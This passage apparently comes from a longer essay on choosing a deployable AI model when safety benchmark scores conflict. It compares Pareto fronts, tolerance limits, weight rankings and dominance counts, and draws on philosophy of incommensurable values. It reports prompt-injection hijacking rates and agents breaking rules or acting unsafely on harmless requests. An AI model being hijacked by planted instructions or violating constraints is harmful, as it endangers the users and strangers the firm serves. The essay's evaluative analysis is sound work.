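The European rule fails any new model that is incomparable with its reference, and the developer can then complete the checks it had hoped to skip. A firm that wants to deploy one of the six non-dominated models in the worked ranking has no such fallback, because all six are incomparable with one another and rejecting incomparable models would leave it with none. The firm needs a further judgement to narrow the list, and which judgement it makes depends on the method it uses.

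### Why incomparable models are not equally safe

If Alder and Birch were equally safe, the smallest improvement to either would make it the safer choice. Suppose Alder's developer cuts its attack success rate from 30% to 28%. The new Alder dominates the old one, but it is still incomparable with Birch, whose rate is 12%. Alder would dominate Birch only if its rate fell to 12% or lower.

Philosophers use the same reasoning about hard choices. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) imagines someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy, neither of which is better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the one in philosophy, as it would if the two had been equally good.

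One objection is that one career may be better even though we can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A person who has tasted both has nothing relevant left to discover, yet may find that neither tastes better and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't beat the coffee.

The objection is stronger for AI models, because a firm often doesn't know how many attacks to expect, and finding out could settle the choice. But more testing wouldn't help a firm that knew every failure rate and attack frequency and still couldn't say whether leaking a customer's medical records is worse than helping to defraud a stranger.

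Search results that can't be ranked against each other are a minor problem, because the user can look at all of them. An archaeologist who gets six graves can check all six and lose only a few minutes on a poor match. A firm, however, usually deploys one model for a job and can't inspect its future behaviour in advance. If two models were equally safe, the firm could choose at random or buy the cheaper one. A random choice between Alder and Birch would determine whether the harm comes mostly from outside attackers or from the firm's own users.

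Choosing between two models can be easy even when neither dominates the other. Chang points out that very different things can usually be compared when one is a very poor example of its kind and the other an excellent one. Grok 4.20 and GPT-OSS-120B come close to this case, since Grok's small lead on AgentDojo hardly makes up for its worse scores elsewhere.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "maximization" for the rule that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. If "better" meant only "dominates", the firm would be justified in choosing Grok under this rule.

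### How acceptable switches can add up to a bad one

Suppose a firm uses Birch, replaces it with Alder, and later replaces Alder with Cedar. Each new model is incomparable with the one before it, so neither switch looks like a mistake. But Birch dominates Cedar, so the firm ends up with a model that scores worse on both evaluations than the one it started with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with a person who keeps switching between law and music, accepting a slightly worse career each time. The philosopher John Broome replies that choosing law over a musical career also means choosing it over any less successful musical career. The person can change their mind, but only by rejecting the earlier choice.

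A firm can follow similar advice by keeping its former models in the comparison. It would then reject Cedar because Birch dominates it, even though Birch is no longer in use.

### Setting a limit for each danger

The firm could start by deciding how much of each danger it will tolerate, for example at most 60% on AgentDojo and 40% on ODCV-Bench. These invented limits are very lax, but limits of 50% and 35% would rule out all eleven models in the published table.

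| Model | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 24 | no |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 50 | 36 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 12 | no |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55 | 33 | yes |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 25 | no |
| Grok 4.20 | 40 | 67 | no |

Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-OSS-20B remain. GPT-OSS-120B, on the second front, also meets both limits, but Qwen 3.5 Plus dominates it. If a model meets the limits, any model that dominates it does too, so the firm can safely start from the first front.

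The firm can set limits without converting the scores to a common unit. If testers gave attackers five independent attempts instead of one, the firm could restate its 60% limit as 99% and get the same result. But a model gets no credit for doing better than a limit requires. Claude's 12% on ODCV-Bench is far below the limit, but that can't make up for its 100% on AgentDojo.

Anyone who sets the limits after seeing the scores can choose which model wins. If the limits equal GLM-5.1's own scores, only GLM-5.1 meets them, because any other model that did would have to dominate it or tie with it, and none does. Limits can be set this way for every model on the front, including models such as GLM-5.1 that would not rank first under any positive weights. The firm should therefore fix its limits before it sees the scores.

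The firm should also decide how to treat measurement error. The ODCV-Bench intervals for Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-OSS-20B both extend above 40%, so either model's true rate could be over the limit. If it required the whole interval to lie within the limit, all eleven models would fail.

The capability tiers in the European Code are separate limits of this kind. Suppose a developer sets the tiers at 75% on both a chemistry test and a hacking test. A model that scores 76% on chemistry and 10% on hacking is over the chemistry limit, and its low hacking score doesn't offset that. A model that scores 74% on both is within the limits but may pose more overall risk, so the Code's separate check of overall risk still matters.

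### Ranking the dangers without choosing exact weights

A firm may know which dangers matter most but not how much more they matter. Suppose it ranks ODCV-Bench first, then AgentDojo, AgentHarm and InjecAgent. Any weights are consistent with this ranking as long as no benchmark gets more weight than one ranked above it.

To compare models under all such weights at once, add up each model's scores in order of importance and keep the running totals:

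| Model | ODCV-Bench | + AgentDojo | + AgentHarm | + InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24 | 124 | 128 | 128 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36 | 86 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 112 | 118 | 118 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 88 | 94 | 94 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67 | 107 | 181 | 183 |

If one model's running totals are never higher than another's, its weighted score is never higher either. Comparison with Claude therefore rules out GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, and comparison with Qwen 3.5 Plus rules out Grok. This leaves Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude.

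To see why this works, let w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₘ ≥ 0 be the weights in order of importance, and let Aₖ be the total of model A's first k scores. Its weighted score is

(w₁ − w₂)A₁ + (w₂ − w₃)A₂ + … + wₘAₘ.

None of the multipliers is negative, so lower running totals can't produce a higher weighted score. The converse also holds, because if model B has a lower total after k benchmarks, B wins when those k benchmarks share all the weight equally.

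This is a special case of a test in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013). That test checks only the extreme sets of weights, from which all the other permitted sets can be built. *Ranking with Partial Information* derives conditions for ranking two options when the weights are only partly known, and applies its method to materials for containing nuclear waste.

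The choice among the three remaining models depends on how much weight ODCV-Bench gets relative to AgentDojo. If these two benchmarks share all the weight, Qwen 3.5 Plus ranks first until ODCV-Bench has 62.5%, GPT-OSS-20B ranks first from there to about 68%, and Claude ranks first above that.

The order of the benchmarks matters even more. Swapping the first two leaves only Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok. Grok remains because the new order allows AgentDojo to have nearly all the weight. If the firm also caps each benchmark's weight at 75%, only Qwen 3.5 Plus remains.

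Unlike limits, running totals treat the four rates as comparable amounts. The table adds the share of runs in which a model broke a rule to the share of attacks that succeeded, which treats a percentage point of each as equally bad. If attackers had five independent attempts, the AgentDojo scores would all lie between 92% and 100%. Claude would then have the lowest total at every step and be the only model left, even though the models and the order of importance were the same.

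The firm could avoid adding rates by applying the order strictly. It would choose the model with the lowest ODCV-Bench score and use the other benchmarks only to break ties. This method also selects Claude, but it lets a one-point lead on ODCV-Bench outweigh any difference on the other three.

### Counting how many models each one dominates

Another method is to count how many other models each model dominates. Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-OSS-20B dominate three each. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 dominate one each, and Grok dominates none.

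Ranking models by how many others they dominate requires no weights or limits, and it puts Grok last, as most people would. But the count depends on which other models are on the list. GLM-5.1 dominates only Kimi K2.5. If the list included three lightly modified versions of Kimi with the same scores, GLM-5.1 would dominate four models and move into first place. The other models on the front wouldn't gain, because none of them dominates Kimi. A developer could exploit this by releasing several weak models that its flagship dominates.

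In *Differentially Private Multi-Objective Selection*, Farias, Brito and colleagues (2024) base their "Pareto score" on the reverse count, the number of candidates that dominate each one. They use it to select a candidate close to the front while adding random noise to protect the people whose data they analyse. All six models on the first front score zero, so this count can't separate them. It can help a firm that has to choose from the second front, where four models dominate Gemini 3.1 Pro and only one dominates GPT-OSS-120B. Near-copies distort this count too, since each copy of a dominating model adds to the count for every model it dominates.

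### Scoring models by front level

*A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2024) gets a finer ranking by running each algorithm many times, measuring every run on several criteria, and sorting all the runs together into fronts. An algorithm's score depends on how many of its runs are in each front.

The paper proposes four ways to calculate the score. In its example, one algorithm has 20, 10 and 1 runs on the first three fronts, and another has 15, 14 and 2.

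| Method | Calculation | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic | Runs on the first front, with later fronts breaking ties | 20 | 15 |
| Linear | 3, 2 and 1 points per run | 81 | 75 |
| Exponential | 1, ½ and ¼ points per run | 25.25 | 22.5 |
| Adaptive | Share of all runs on the first front, plus share on the first two, plus share on all three | 1.58 | 1.42 |

All four methods agree here, but they don't always. Ibrahim and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 15 test problems, with 20 runs on each. On the hardest version of the problems, with 15 objectives, one algorithm came second by the Olympic method and sixth by the linear one. Of its 300 runs, 232 were on the first front, but some were as far down as the twelfth. Anyone using these methods has to decide how much a bad run should count against a good one.

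With only one score vector per model, all six models are on the first front and tie under every method. To break the tie, a tester would need to repeat the whole set of evaluations several times. Even then, Grok might rank well, because a run could dominate one of Grok's only if its AgentDojo score were at least as low, and other models would rarely produce such a run.

### Picking one point from the front

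Search engines and recommendation systems also have to settle on one design. Paparella, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, review several formulas for choosing a single point from a front:

- **Distance from an ideal:** choose the point closest to the best value on every measure. Pareto Gold, the refinement of the galaxy search, similarly uses a single distance to order the front.
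- **Hypervolume:** choose the point that encloses the largest volume between itself and a bad reference point. If the reference is 100% failure on every benchmark, the volume is the product of the model's pass rates.
- **Knee point:** choose the point beyond which a small gain on one measure costs a lot on another. One version draws many random sets of weights and picks the point that comes first most often.

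The next table shows the results of these formulas for the six models on the published front. The "best achieved" ideal consists of the lowest score any model achieved on each benchmark.

| Model | Distance from best achieved | Distance from zero | Product of pass rates | Share of random weights that put it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2 | 102.9 | 0 | under 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.0 | 61.7 | 0.31 | 66% |
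| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.0 | 100.9 | 0 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9 | 64.4 | 0.28 | 1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.0 | 100.9 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 89.0 | 107.6 | 0.05 | 3% |

Qwen 3.5 Plus wins on three of the four measures, but GPT-OSS-20B is slightly closer to the best achieved scores. If the ideal is set to zero instead of those scores, a different model is closest, but the dominance order stays the same.

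Multiplying pass rates gives a score of zero to any model that fails completely on one evaluation. GPT-5.4 and Claude score zero because of AgentDojo, however safe they are elsewhere, and so rank below Grok. Claude does much better under random weights, because many of them give AgentDojo little weight. Each of these formulas includes an assumption about how failures trade off, even though it may look neutral because nobody has to choose a weight.

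Paparella and colleagues propose a formula called Population Distance from Utopia, which uses individual cases instead of averages. It sets a target for each case, squares each result's distance from its target, and adds the squares. Suppose one model always produces harm of severity 2, while another produces harm of severity 4 half the time and none otherwise. Their averages are the same, but with a target of zero, the second model's total is twice as large. A firm especially worried about severe failures might want this, but it would need several scores for each case, and AgentHarm and AgentDojo have no cases in common.

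Checking the data could help more than any of these formulas. Reversing the AgentDojo column leaves only GPT-5.4 and Claude on the Pareto front, and both meet the firm's limits. Ranking ODCV-Bench first then selects Claude. Claude also ranks first on both distance measures, on the product of pass rates, and under 86% of random weightings. GPT-5.4 ranks first only if AgentHarm has more than six times the weight of ODCV-Bench.

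The dominance count is the exception, since GPT-5.4 dominates nine models and Claude dominates eight. Of the two, only GPT-5.4 dominates Qwen 3.5 Plus, because Claude failed three of the 50 AgentHarm tasks and Qwen failed two.

### Choosing by what the model will do

A firm that knows how it will use a model can replace some of these abstract judgements with facts. Suppose it expects H harmful requests and T attacks a month. Of the two invented models, Alder would fail in 0.02H + 0.30T cases and Birch in 0.10H + 0.12T. Birch therefore has fewer failures if the firm expects more than four attacks for every nine harmful requests.

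An agent that reads outside email for a few trusted employees will probably face more attacks than harmful requests, so Birch is the better choice. A public chatbot that reads only its users' messages gives outside attackers little opportunity, which favours Alder. If the firm needs both products, it can use a different model for each.

The calculation counts every failure as equally harmful. If a hijacking did ten times as much damage as complying with a harmful request, Birch would be better even if it faced only four attacks for every ninety harmful requests. The firm can also reduce the damage from a hijacking, for instance by requiring a person to approve any payment.

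The intended use can also make an evaluation irrelevant. A firm whose agent reads only documents written inside the firm may not need to consider AgentDojo or InjecAgent scores. It would then choose between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which form the Pareto front on the other two benchmarks. But the firm has to be sure that no outside text, such as a customer's email pasted into a report, can reach the agent.

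An agent that reads untrusted web pages must resist hijacking, so the choice depends heavily on the doubtful column. On the published scores, the firm would prefer Grok or Qwen 3.5 Plus and avoid GPT-5.4 and Claude. If the column is reversed, that preference is backwards. Before choosing, the firm should run its own tests with the attacks placed in web pages, because Sakib and colleagues found that the same attack can succeed far more often in one place than in another.

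Such an agent can also behave unsafely without being hijacked. Li and colleagues describe another benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, in which agents use real tools, including a web browser. Even harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake, and the rates were highest with web browsing tools. A firm that looked only at attack success rates would miss these failures.

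### When the harms differ in kind

Even a firm that knows how often each failure will happen may not know how to compare the consequences. Most benchmarks don't help with this. Li and colleagues examined 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found only two that weight failures by severity. In their example, a simple failure rate counts an agent's sending an unnecessary notification the same as its transferring $10,000 to the wrong account.

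Money can serve as a common measure for some harms. The firm can repay $10,000, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again. The philosopher James Griffin calls this irreplaceability and warns against treating it as proof that two options can't be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can regret what they gave up even when they clearly chose the better option. The firm may therefore be right to protect medical records first and still owe something to the people its choice left less protected.

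The victims may also differ. The victim is usually a stranger when a user gets an agent to commit fraud, but is often the user, who may be a paying customer, when an attacker hijacks the agent. A firm that considers only its own losses will tend to prioritize protecting customers over strangers, because it can lose the customers' business.

Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, and the same is true of "safer." Birch may be safer for the firm's customers and Alder safer for everyone else, so which model is safer depends on whom the firm is trying to protect.

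Another approach is to ask what the firm owes to each group. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She argues that people ordinarily consider their obligations to each person, without comparing the overall value of a mother and a friend. A firm might have promised to keep its customers' data private and also have a duty not to help anyone defraud the public.

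Obligations can settle the choice, for example if the law forbids one of the harms outright. But they can also conflict, and Chang replies to Anderson that some situations require a comparison. If every available model is likely to breach one obligation or the other, the firm has to decide which breach is worse or deploy none.
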